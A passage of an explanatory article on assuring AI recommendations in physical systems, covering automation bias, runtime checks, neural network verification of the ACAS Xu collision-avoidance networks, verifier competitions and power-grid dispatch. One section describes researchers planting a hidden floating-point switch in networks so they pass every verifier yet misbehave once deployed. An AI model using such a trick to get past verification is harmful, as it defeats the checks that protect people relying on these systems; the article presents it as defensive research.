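# Guarantees for AI recommendations in physical systems: traceability, hard limits and independent checking

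## What it means to guarantee an AI recommendation

AI decision support is the use of an AI system to produce a recommendation, plan, estimate or warning that a person or another system then acts on. In power grids, aircraft, hospitals and industrial plants, that output may be a generator setting, a diversion airport, a drug dose or a valve position, and a wrong one can damage equipment or injure people. Under full automation, the output would control the machinery directly. Air traffic controllers around the world use many support systems, but none that automates their decisions, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026). A controller who receives an AI recommendation can accept, override or modify it, as *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets out, and the control system logs the controller's action. The recipient can also be a machine. In *Integrate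 Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha gives the example of a flight guidance system that is too complex for the highest safety certification and issues steering commands to an autopilot that has it.

Decision support lets someone stop a bad output before anything moves, but people often follow the output without checking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested airline pilots in a simulator. On a flight to Hamburg, the pilots learned that the airport had closed, and a decision aid recommended Hanover. The aid did not account for the other diverted aircraft that were filling Hanover up, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the data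 in its table. Six of the eight pilots who saw only the recommendation chose Hanover without considering the traffic, as did one of the eight who had the same airport data but no recommendation. The groups were small, and the aid was a hand-tuned scoring formula, not machine learning.

Doctors did better in another simulation. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians set fluid and drug doses for the coming hour and then saw what they took to be an AI's advice. They stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting the cases where they asked for a senior opinion, but they also stopped 29% of the safe ones. One plausible reason they did better than the pilots is that the unsafe doses were extreme enough for a trained person to notice, whereas nothing on the pilots' screen showed Hanover running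 out of room. Visibility can't be the only factor, though. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study of 27 radiologists in which even very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. A person's approval is therefore weak evidence that an output is safe, and a guarantee needs stronger evidence.

A guarantee is a stated property of an output, together with the evidence for it and the conditions under which it holds. For physical systems, the three most important properties are that someone can trace the output to its inputs, that it respects hard physical limits, and that something other than the AI has checked it. A water tank can illustrate each one.

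### The tank

The tank is 10 m high and has a floor area of 1 square metre, so every cubic metre of water raises the level by 1 m. The level is 8 m. Once an hour, an AI system receives the sensor reading and recommends a steady net inflow (water in minus water out) for the next hour.

To check a recommendation, engineers need a system model, which is a mathematical description of the physical system. In this example, the model is that the new level equals the old level plus the net inflow. They also need a specification, which is a written, checkable statement of what an output must satisfy. Here, the specification is that the level must never exceed 10 m. That limit is a hard constraint, meaning one that may never be broken. Keeping the tank nearly full while spending little on pumping is a goal, which operators can trade off against other goals. A recommendation is feasible if it satisfies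 every hard constraint in the specification, so when the level is 8 m, any net inflow up to 2 cubic metres is feasible. A feasible recommendation is not necessarily useful. For example, an AI that recommended a negative net inflow every hour until the tank was empty would satisfy this specification but leave the town that draws on the tank without water.

Traceability is the ability to show which inputs, sources, model version and steps produced a given output. For the tank, the record would include the 8.0 m sensor reading and its time, the version of the AI model, the recommendation, the result of any check and what the valve then did. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, add that the logs should reveal tampering. An explanation that a second program constructs afterwards is a poor substitute. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026),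 in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, point out that the usual methods fit a simpler model around one decision, and this model may not reflect what the original computed. Even a perfect record cannot stop the tank from overflowing, but it lets an investigator find out later why it did.

Independent verification is a check by a method, tool or party that does not fail in the same ways as whatever produced the output. An AI model's review of its own recommendation would not count. A separate program that adds the inflow to the sensor reading is independent of the AI, though both rely on the same sensor.

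### Testing and proof

Evidence for a hard limit comes from testing, a proof over all inputs, a runtime check of each output, or a statistical bound.

Testing is the most familiar way to check an AI's recommendations. Engineers could feed the AI every level from 0 to 10 m in steps of 10 cm and confirm that all 101 recommendations are feasible. A single failure would show that the AI can give infeasible recommendations. But the test doesn't cover the levels in between, so an AI that fails only between 8.02 and 8.04 m would pass.

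A long run without failures is limited evidence that a system will stay safe. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) starts from the target for airliners, which is about one catastrophic failure per billion hours. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run for as long again without failing is roughly even. Showing that a system meets the airliner target by testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years, and more than a century even with a thousand copies running at once. Aircraft makers reduce the testing needed by using prior knowledge. If analysis of the design has already made them 95% confident that the system has no faults, a test run without failures supports a prediction about ten times as long as the run. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt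 that this reasoning applies to machine-learned components, because the prior confidence has to come from understanding why the system works.

A proof covers every input in a stated set, the input domain, which for the tank is every level from 0 to 10 m. Take an AI so simple that it always recommends nine tenths of the free space. From level h the tank ends the hour at

h + 0.9 × (10 − h) = 9 + 0.1h,

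which is at most 10 whenever h is at most 10. One line of algebra has dealt with infinitely many levels, including those between 8.02 and 8.04 m. A trained neural network is a far longer formula, and neural network verification is the work of proving, usually with specialised software, that such a network meets a specification for every input in a domain.

The proof is only as reliable as the verifier, the program that produces it. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it can settle every question given enough time. Suppose a crude verifier treats the level and the recommendation separately. The level is at most 10 m and the recommendation at most 9 cubic metres, so the verifier can conclude only that the sum is at most 19. It has to answer "unknown", although the algebra settled the question at once. This verifier is sound but incomplete. Incompleteness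 is a nuisance, but an unsound verifier could pass an AI that floods the building. The scoring in the field's annual contest reflects this difference. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, gets nothing for "unknown" or for running out of time, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers generally don't know the right answers beforehand. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a reported violation only if the tool reporting it can produce an input that breaks the property.

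The proof also assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, but the computer running it rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that, with one common number format and rounding rule, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 comes out as 0 while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 comes out as 1, so the order of operations can change the result. A verifier that is sound for the ideal network can therefore be wrong about the deployed one. The leading verifiers ignore these implementation details, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). For a tank whose software nobody has tampered with, a small safety margin would probably cover the difference, but the proof does not establish that.

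### The runtime check and its fallback

A runtime check tests each output before use and applies a fallback if the output fails. If the AI recommends 2.5 cubic metres, the check adds 2.5 to 8, gets 10.5, rejects the recommendation and sets the net inflow to zero, so the tank stays at 8 m. The check doesn't depend on how the AI works. But it doesn't guarantee anything about the next recommendation or how often the tank will end up on the fallback, which would be every time if the AI always recommended too much.

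Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Sha illustrates this with sorting. A fast, complicated sorting program that nobody can verify runs alongside a slow, verified one. A small verified program makes sure that the fast one only rearranges items and checks that its result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program does the job. Sometimes the AI can make checking easier by delivering a certificate, a piece of evidence that comes with the output and that a small trusted program can check. The tank example barely needs a certificate, which would just be the sum 8 + 1.8 = 9.8. For a plan with thousands of interacting limits, the evidence may be hard to find but quick to check.

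In control engineering this pattern is called the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes it as an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. The monitor often cannot determine whether a command is correct, and in Sha's account it does not have to. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller builds on the older, well-understood control laws of the 747. The aircraft should stay within the region where the secondary controller could keep it stable. More recently, *GURU* (2026) has applied the pattern to learned agents, using a rules engine to choose between the agents and a validated solver.

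The guarantee now depends on the simple parts, the monitor and the fallback. Engineers have to verify that faults in the AI cannot corrupt either one, that both act in time, and that the fallback works from whatever state the last accepted command has left the system in. The last condition is easy to miss. Suppose the tank's valve still lets in 0.1 cubic metres an hour when closed. A recommendation of 2 is feasible, since it brings the level to exactly 10 m, but the tank then overflows even though the fallback closes the valve. If operators need up to two hours to arrive and drain the tank, the check has to reject any recommendation that would bring the level above 9.8 m.

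### One output, or the tank over time

The leaking valve shows that a property of one output can differ from a property of the tank. An open-loop property concerns a single output for a single input, such as "at a reading of 8 m, the recommendation is at most 2 cubic metres". A closed-loop property concerns the physical system over time as it follows the outputs, such as "the tank never overflows". A correct proof that the AI never recommends more than 2 cubic metres at any level would be of little use, because 2 cubic metres is too much at 9 m. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that verified properties of a model give practical assurance only when someone has connected them to the requirements of the whole system.

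Under the nine-tenths rule, if the level is at most 10 m now, it is at most 10 m an hour from now, and the same argument applies to every later hour. This argument relies on the system model. If the tank is open at the top and a downpour adds 50 litres an hour that the model leaves out, a level of 8 m rises to 9.85 m after one hour and would pass 10.03 m after two. The tank then overflows even though every recommendation was feasible according to the model.

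### When the sensor is wrong

Suppose the sensor reads 0.5 m too low, showing 8 m when the true level is 8.5 m. The AI recommends adding 2 cubic metres, the runtime check computes 8 + 2 = 10 and approves it, and half a cubic metre of water overflows. The nine-tenths rule, for which there is a proof, would have recommended 1.8 cubic metres and also caused an overflow. Tests with a working sensor would not have revealed the error, and the record would accurately show the sensor's reading of 8.0 m. As Bloomfield and Rushby write, "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model." Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that the classical Simplex guarantee assumes the monitor knows the full state of the system.

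A statistical bound can account for this kind of uncertainty. Engineers could compare the sensor with a dipstick on many occasions and conclude that in at least 95% of hours the true level is no more than 0.3 m above the reading. Conformal prediction is one way to turn past errors into such a bound. The check would then allow at most 1.7 cubic metres at a reading of 8 m. But the bound applies only over a long run of hours that resemble the past ones. It allows for about one bad hour a day and doesn't identify which one. If the sensor reads 0.5 m too low in that hour, even 1.7 cubic metres is too much.

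How the check uses statistics also matters. Wan and colleagues consider a check that runs a separate statistical test on each proposal and has a 5% chance of admitting an unsafe one. If the AI may try again after each rejection and the errors are independent, the chance that some unsafe proposal gets through rises to 40% after ten tries and 92% after fifty. Their remedy is to use statistics only to estimate the state. The check first works out a range that very probably contains the true level, then admits only inflows that are safe at every level in that range. Retrying no longer makes an unsafe inflow more likely to get through, because the range does not depend on what the AI proposes. The chance of an overflow is then at most the chance that the true level ever leaves its range, plus the chance that the engineers' argument for the fallback is mistaken. This limit holds even if someone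 replaces the AI with a worse one, provided that nothing reaches the valve without passing the check.

Wan and colleagues also prove that a better check cannot make up for a sensor that gives the same reading in two different situations. Let α be the chance of admitting a proposal in a situation where it is unsafe, β the chance of refusing the same proposal in another where it is safe, and δ a measure, from 0 to 1, of how well the available data distinguish the two situations. Then α + β + δ is at least 1. If the sensor shows 8 m whether the true level is 8 or 8.5 m, δ is zero, so a check that always admits 2 cubic metres when that is safe will also always admit it when it is unsafe. The check can avoid this by admitting only inflows that are safe at both levels, here 1.5 cubic metres, or by going to the fallback.

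The other option is better data, which for the tank means a second instrument. If two instruments each fail once in ten thousand demands, they will fail together once in a hundred million only if their failures are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply the rates on that assumption, and confirming it would take the same impossible amount of testing as before. A second sensor of the same make could have the same 0.5 m error. A float switch that shuts the inlet at 9.8 m works on a different principle and would have caught this fault, though a hard frost might still disable both the switch and the sensor.

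## Aircraft collision avoidance: what was proved about the networks, and what was not

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it takes the positions and speeds of its own aircraft (the ownship) and a nearby aircraft (the intruder), and advises the ownship to turn or carry on. It belongs to the ACAS X family of systems, which the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing to improve on TCAS, the collision avoidance system that large commercial aircraft must carry. Researchers have built small neural networks that could run ACAS Xu, and these have become one of the most popular test cases in neural network verification. Since 2017, several groups have proved properties of these networks, and one group has shown that the networks can steer an aircraft into a collision.

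### From one table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS X used a computer to work out in advance which advice best balances the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts, and stored the answers in a lookup table. For ACAS Xu the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, according to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), and there was concern that certified avionics hardware might not have enough memory for it. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

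Development of ACAS Xu had centred on the table, and Katz and colleagues describe the networks as a potential replacement for it. The results below therefore apply to research prototypes rather than a system in service, and a flaw in the networks may not be present in the table.

Each network has five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading, in radians
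- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, in radians
- v_own, the ownship's speed in feet per second
- v_int, the intruder's speed in feet per second

Two further quantities, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network runs. The previous advisory has five possible values, and the designers divided the time into nine steps from 0 to 100 seconds, which gives the 45 networks. Each network scores five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

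### How Reluplex turns a property into a search

Reluplex tries to prove that a network has a property by searching for an input that violates the property. If it shows that no such input exists, the property holds.

The networks are hard to verify because of their rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each of the 45 networks has 300 of them, in six layers of 50. A ReLU is active when it receives a positive number, which it passes on unchanged, and inactive when it receives a negative number, which it turns into 0. If we knew which units were active, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and standard software could quickly check whether any input breaks the property.

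A network with only two ReLUs shows how splitting into cases helps. Let it compute

max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

for inputs x from −1 to 1, and suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each unit on its own can reach 1, so a verifier that looks at them separately can conclude only that the sum is at most 2. Now split on the first unit. If it is active, x is at least 0, so the second unit contributes nothing and the output is x, which is at most 1. If it is inactive, x is at most 0 and the output is −x, which is also at most 1. Neither case contains a violation, so the property holds.

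With 300 units there are 2^300 combinations of active and inactive, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Reluplex puts off splitting for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities (unrelated to the Simplex architecture for runtime checks). It treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, temporarily allows mismatches between them, and then repairs these one at a time. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Each split also narrows the range of values that other units can take, and the researchers often found that they needed to split on only about 10% of the units.

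Reluplex and five general-purpose solvers were tested on eight simple queries about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Reluplex answered all eight, each in 93 seconds or less. The best of the other solvers answered three.

Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It periodically measures the accumulated rounding error and, if the error exceeds one millionth, recomputes its equations from the original ones. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this raises confidence in the results but does not guarantee that they are sound. The 2017 proofs are therefore valid only if rounding errors did not change any of the results.

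### The ten properties

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties. Property 3 states that if the intruder is directly ahead and coming towards the ownship, the network will not advise clear of conflict. As a formula, for every input with

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

the network must satisfy

score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores.

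The conditions on the inputs define the input domain, and the inequality on the scores is the specification. The other nine properties have the same form.

| Property | Networks tested | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for clear of conflict stays below a threshold | 45 | Held on 41, no answer on 4 |
| 2. Same encounter: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 |
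| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 | Held on all |
| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away but slower than the ownship: never clear of conflict | 42 | Held on all |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Held |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Held |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
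| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Failed |
| 9. Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Held |
| 10. Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 1 | Held |

The researchers later decided that breaking property 2 was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may keep advising turns even when the intruder is far away. The specification therefore needed correcting. The failure of property 8 was a real error, since the network disagreed with the table on at least one input. Simulations had already shown signs of the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

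### Why this did not establish safety

All ten are open-loop properties, so they leave out what the aircraft do after the advisory.

Property 3 applies when the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from meeting. In that time, a strong turn would move the ownship sideways by about 25 feet. A near mid-air collision, which the system exists to prevent, means coming within 500 feet horizontally while vertical separation is lost. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will have one whatever the network advises, because even good advice comes too late. Property 3 is still worth having, since a network that violated it would be alarming.

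Proving properties about longer distances would not show that following the advisories avoids collisions either. The system reconsiders its advice every second, so it could advise a sensible left turn and then a right turn that undoes it. Katz and colleagues knew this, and suggested combining their method with work on safe regions to check that the advisories do prevent collisions when followed.

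### Working backwards from the collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the closed-loop property that two aircraft never have a near mid-air collision if the ownship follows the networks' advice. To make the task as easy for the networks as they could, they assumed perfect sensors, an ownship that keeps a constant speed and carries out every turn immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. A proof under these assumptions would not have covered real flights, which have noisy sensors, delays and manoeuvring intruders, but a collision under them could not be blamed on those difficulties.

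Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions, because an encounter can begin in too many ways to follow each one forwards. They divided all the possible collision states into small blocks and calculated, for each block, where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. Once the last advisory is fixed, the motion over one second is a linear transformation, so reversing it gives the exact set of earlier states. They then discarded the states in which the network would have issued a different advisory, and stepped back another second from the rest.

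Each trail ends in one of two ways. If no earlier states remain, the system cannot reach that collision. If the trail gets back to a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, which is outside the system's operating range, the researchers have a complete path from an ordinary starting point to a collision.

There are infinitely many states to check at every step, so the method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. One run of the network then gives its output for every state in a grid cell. Any proof therefore applies only to the system with rounding. Bak and Tran could replay each counterexample on the original networks without rounding. If the original system avoided the collision, they made the grid finer and tried again. They prove that this procedure ends either with a proof for the rounded system or with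 a collision in the original one.

Bak and Tran's first grid had steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, which gave 1,267,200 blocks to check. The search usually found a path to a collision in less than a minute, and the aircraft also collided when the researchers replayed the path with the original networks. In one case, a slow ownship was advised to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, but it was already too late. Extending the system's range might fix that. Another case is more worrying because the collision would not have happened without the system. The intruder was coming from behind, and the ownship was already moving out of its path when the network advised a turn that brought the ownship back into it. In a third encounter, which took 159 seconds to develop, the advice flipped from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the end. At that moment the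 angle θ jumped from −π to π. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of the scale, and Bak and Tran suspect that the jump caused the collision.

The researchers then looked for conditions under which the system is safe. They proved that the rounded system never leads to a collision when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. Those speeds are roughly 590 to 710 knots, faster than airliners cruise, so the proof is of little use for most drones. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second the proof failed, and with the original networks a collision occurred at 964.1 feet per second.

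This would have been hard to find by simulation. The developers of ACAS Xu had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran repeated a run of that size a hundred times, with random starting points and their own idealised assumptions. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, each run produced about 17 collisions, nearly all with a very fast intruder and a slow ownship. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, 150 million simulations produced about seven collisions in total, all with the ownship flying at 343 feet per second or slower. A developer who saw only those results might well have concluded that faster drones were safe.

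The aircraft's own software could also round the inputs in the same way before running the network. The proof would then apply to the system that flies, apart from the idealised assumptions about sensors and motion. The method only has to run the network, so it works for a network of any size or type. The number of inputs must be small, though, because each one multiplies the number of grid cells.

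### Deriving the property from the physics

Katz and colleagues chose their properties because they seemed sensible. It is safer to work out from the physics which property of a single output is enough to keep the system safe over time. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) does this with a control envelope, which describes all the actions permitted in each state and leaves the controller to choose among them.

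The running example is a car with cruise control that follows another car driving at constant speed. A network sets the acceleration at least once every T seconds, anywhere between full braking and a fixed maximum. The gap between the cars must never reach zero. The envelope always permits full braking. It permits keeping the current speed if the state meets one condition, and any other acceleration if the state meets a second.

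School mechanics gives an idea of what such conditions look like. Let p be the gap, v the speed at which the car is closing it, and B the strongest possible braking. Full braking uses up a distance of v²/(2B) before the car stops closing in, so the gap must always be larger than that. If the car first accelerates at a for T seconds and then brakes fully, it needs

p > vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B).

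Suppose the car is closing at 10 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s², and has a controller that chooses a new acceleration every second. The car may keep its speed (a = 0) only if the gap is more than 20 m. At 15 m it must brake at about 2.2 m/s² or harder, and at 10 m even full braking is not enough. As with the water tank with the leaking valve, the controller may do anything that leaves the fallback workable.

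The method then has three steps. Someone first proves, with a theorem prover for systems that mix software and continuous motion, that a car which starts with a sufficient gap and always stays within the envelope will never crash. This proof involves no neural network and holds for a trip of any length. Software then extracts from it a formula that relates the current state to the permissible outputs. Finally, a verifier has to show that

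if the state is in the safe region, the network's output is one that the envelope permits

for every state in the region. This is an open-loop property, so tools for verifying networks can deal with it. Teuber and colleagues prove that whenever it holds, the car with the network in control is as safe as the envelope, for unlimited time. The same formula could serve as a runtime check on each output, but a proof in advance means that the check would never have to intervene.

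The usual verifiers accept only linear conditions, so they can't handle the squares in this one. Teuber and colleagues wrote software that encloses the curved boundaries between straight lines, passes the pieces to an existing verifier, and checks each apparent counterexample against the exact formula. For cruise control, the software took 47 to 300 seconds, depending on the network and the approximation, to prove the network safe or list every region where it was unsafe.

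Teuber and colleagues also applied the method to aircraft, using networks from a system related to ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. They tested eight networks, one for each previous advisory other than "clear of conflict". Each network has 270 ReLUs and chooses among nine advisories. Other researchers had already published a proven envelope for the manoeuvres. Teuber and colleagues considered intruders in level flight, with a height difference of up to 8,000 feet and between 6 and 40 seconds before a near mid-air collision.

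The software proved two of the eight networks safe, those for "do not climb" and "do not descend", in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, and the software listed every region of inputs in which each network gives advice that the envelope forbids. The number of regions ranged from 5,259 to 49,428 per network. In one example, the previous advice was to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network's next advice was to descend at that rate, and a near mid-air collision followed six seconds later.

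The two proofs leave out the moments when the network advises "clear of conflict", and they assume that the encounter starts inside the safe region and that the intruder stays level. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for both of the networks that had passed.

### The network on paper and the network in the computer

The verifiers used for these results do not model how the aircraft's computer rounds. Rounding errors depend on the number format and the order of operations. For example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

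Szász and colleagues turned such differences into an attack. They built networks containing a hidden switch that reacts to the order or precision of the calculations. Such a network behaves well when computed exactly, but on a computer with the right characteristics the switch activates and the network can start giving the wrong answer for most inputs. Every verifier they tried passed networks that misbehaved once deployed. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because it would still be checking the idealized network rather than the one that runs on the computer. A verifier could allow for rounding if it were given the order of operations that leads to the most extreme result, but on parallel hardware the order can change from one run to the next.

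The attacker has to plant the switch and know the target computer, so a collision avoidance manufacturer that trains its own network and controls the hardware is at less risk than one that buys a network with a proof attached. The problem also occurs without an attacker. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another, purely because of rounding.

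One response is to verify the code that implements a network instead of its mathematical formula. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* does this with general software verifiers, which prove facts about ordinary code. Earlier attempts to use them on networks had mixed results. One of the paper's examples is SoftSign, which some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as its input grows, but its 32-bit version sometimes does, so a proof that assumes it never decreases could be wrong about the code. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same difference between exact and computer arithmetic for proofs that rely on a limit to how fast a network's output can change with its input.

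Szász and colleagues mention another option, running the network in fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known bound. Bak and Tran's method avoids most of the difficulty because it runs the network instead of reasoning about it. Its results include the effects of rounding, as long as the verifying computer rounds the same way as the one on the aircraft.

### What verifiers can handle now

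The annual competition, VNN-COMP, best shows how far the tools have come. In 2025, seven ranked tools competed on 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones, which had less support among the participants. Each benchmark is a set of related instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 of about 2,700 instances in the regular track, proving 1,493 and finding violations in 1,082. It computes bounds on the values in each layer and splits the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose. Three tools settled all 186 instances of the original ACAS Xu problem, with a limit of 116 seconds for each instance. The property being checked holds in 139 of them and fails in 47. In 2017, Reluplex took about 110 hours to prove property 1 for 41 of the networks, and it got no answer for property 7.

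| Benchmark | Parameters in the network | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Right kind of advice in a stated range of encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Control certificates (cersyve) | 1,000 to 4,000 | Controller keeps the system safe from every certified state | 12 of 12 |
| Quadrotor stability (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | Controller brings the aircraft back to a stable state | 80 of 80 |
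| VGGNet16 | 138 million | Small pixel changes do not alter the label | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small pixel changes do not alter the label | 129 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small pixel changes do not alter the label | 125 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the competition has 138 million, but each question about it concerns slight changes to a single image, in some cases to a single pixel. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, yet the tool failed on more than a third of their instances because their internal functions are harder to bound. In control, the property usually has to cover the whole operating range, and the networks analysed for such properties are still small. Teuber and colleagues considered their 270 ReLUs to be at the frontier for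 these properties in 2024. The control benchmarks in the table also cover a large region of states, and their networks have at most a few thousand parameters and six inputs.

The tools also make mistakes. In one benchmark of 50 instances, the designers hid a counterexample in each, so any claimed proof is wrong. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, found 30 and claimed proofs for 12 of the others. CORA, which came fourth, found none and claimed 18 proofs. On the CIFAR-100 images, NNV came first under the strict scoring rule, with 190 claimed proofs. The organisers then rescored with a tolerance of one millionth for rounding in the counterexamples. Nineteen of NNV's proofs then counted as wrong, and it dropped to last place.

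A manufacturer should therefore not rely on a single verifier just because its developers say it is sound. Running two tools helps if they work differently, but several of the leading ones now use similar methods and could share an error. It would be better if each proof came with a certificate that others could check, which Kaulen and colleagues name as a longer-term goal for the competition. Violations are already easy to check by running the network on the reported input, except in borderline cases where the result depends on the machine. Ladner and colleagues published the results of the 2026 competition in November.

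An event called ARCH-COMP includes a smaller competition for closed-loop verification. It covers neural networks that control physical systems described by differential equations, and in 2026 four tools attempted 12 benchmark problems. The organisers call it a friendly competition and chose the problems by compromise, so the problems may suit some tools better than others. Closed-loop tools usually follow the system for a fixed time, which Teuber and colleagues put at seconds rather than minutes or hours, but one of the collisions Bak and Tran found took more than two and a half minutes to develop.

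## Power-grid dispatch: bounding the worst violation a network can cause

Grid operators repeatedly decide how much each power station should generate. They look for the cheapest combination that meets demand while keeping line loads and voltages within their limits, a problem called optimal power flow. A neural network can approximate the solution much faster than conventional software, but its recommendation may break a limit. Researchers studying power grids have mostly asked how large the worst violation can be, whereas those studying ACAS Xu asked whether a network could ever give the wrong kind of advice. Size matters for grids because a generator setting that is 1 MW too high is far less serious than one that is 1,000 MW too high.

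### What optimal power flow has to satisfy

In a model of a grid, a bus is a point where equipment connects, such as a substation, and lines carry power between buses. Some buses have generators, some have loads (customers' demand) and some have neither. The loads are the input to optimal power flow. The output is a setting for every generator, and it has to satisfy four kinds of hard constraint:

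- At every bus, the power flowing in equals the power flowing out.
- Every generator stays between its minimum and maximum output. This applies both to active power, which does useful work, and to reactive power, which surges back and forth between generators and equipment and helps to hold up the voltage.
- No line carries more current than it can take without overheating.
- The voltage at every bus stays within a band around its nominal value.

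Engineers usually express these quantities per unit, as multiples of a base value. On a 345 kV line, 1 per unit is 345 kV and 0.95 per unit is about 328 kV. For power, the public test grids normally use a base of 100 MW, so a generator that exceeds its limit by 0.5 per unit is producing 50 MW too much.

Alternating current makes the problem hard. The voltage at a bus rises and falls many times a second, so it has a timing as well as a size. Engineers represent it as a point in a plane, where the distance from the centre is the size and the angle is the timing. Power depends on products of voltages, so the balance equations are quadratic. If the voltage limits require a size between 0.95 and 1.05 per unit, the permitted points form a ring. Two points at distance 1 from the centre and 60 degrees apart are both in the ring, but the point halfway between them is only 0.87 from the centre, which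 is below the limit. A problem is nonconvex if a mixture of two permitted solutions can be forbidden. On such a problem, a solver that improves its solution in small steps can get stuck at one that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

The French engineer Carpentier first formulated the AC optimal power flow problem in 1962. According to FERC's *Optimal Power Flow and Formulation Papers*, a series that the US energy regulator issued in 2012 and 2013, there was still no fast and robust way to solve it fifty years later, and a good one might save tens of billions of dollars a year. Sadat and Kim (2021), in *Numerical Performance of Different Formulations for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow*, still describe a nonconvex problem that operators need to solve in almost real time. Operators solve approximations instead, as often as every five minutes for real-time markets.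 The usual approximation, confusingly called DC optimal power flow, assumes that the size of the voltage is the same everywhere. This makes the equations linear and quick to solve, but the solution can't show whether voltages stay within their limits.

With a neural network, most of the computation is done in advance. Researchers solve tens of thousands of examples with conventional software, then train the network to predict the settings directly from the loads. This is attractive when wind and solar output is uncertain and operators want to examine many scenarios. However, ordinary training does not guarantee that the predicted settings will stay within the limits for loads that were not in the training data.

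### Bounding a small network by hand

Suppose a network recommends the output g of a generator whose limit is 78 MW. Its only input is a town's demand d, which ranges from 60 to 100 MW, and a second generator supplies whatever the first does not. The network has three ReLUs,

h₁ = max(0, d − 60), h₂ = max(0, d − 80), h₃ = max(0, d − 90),

and it recommends

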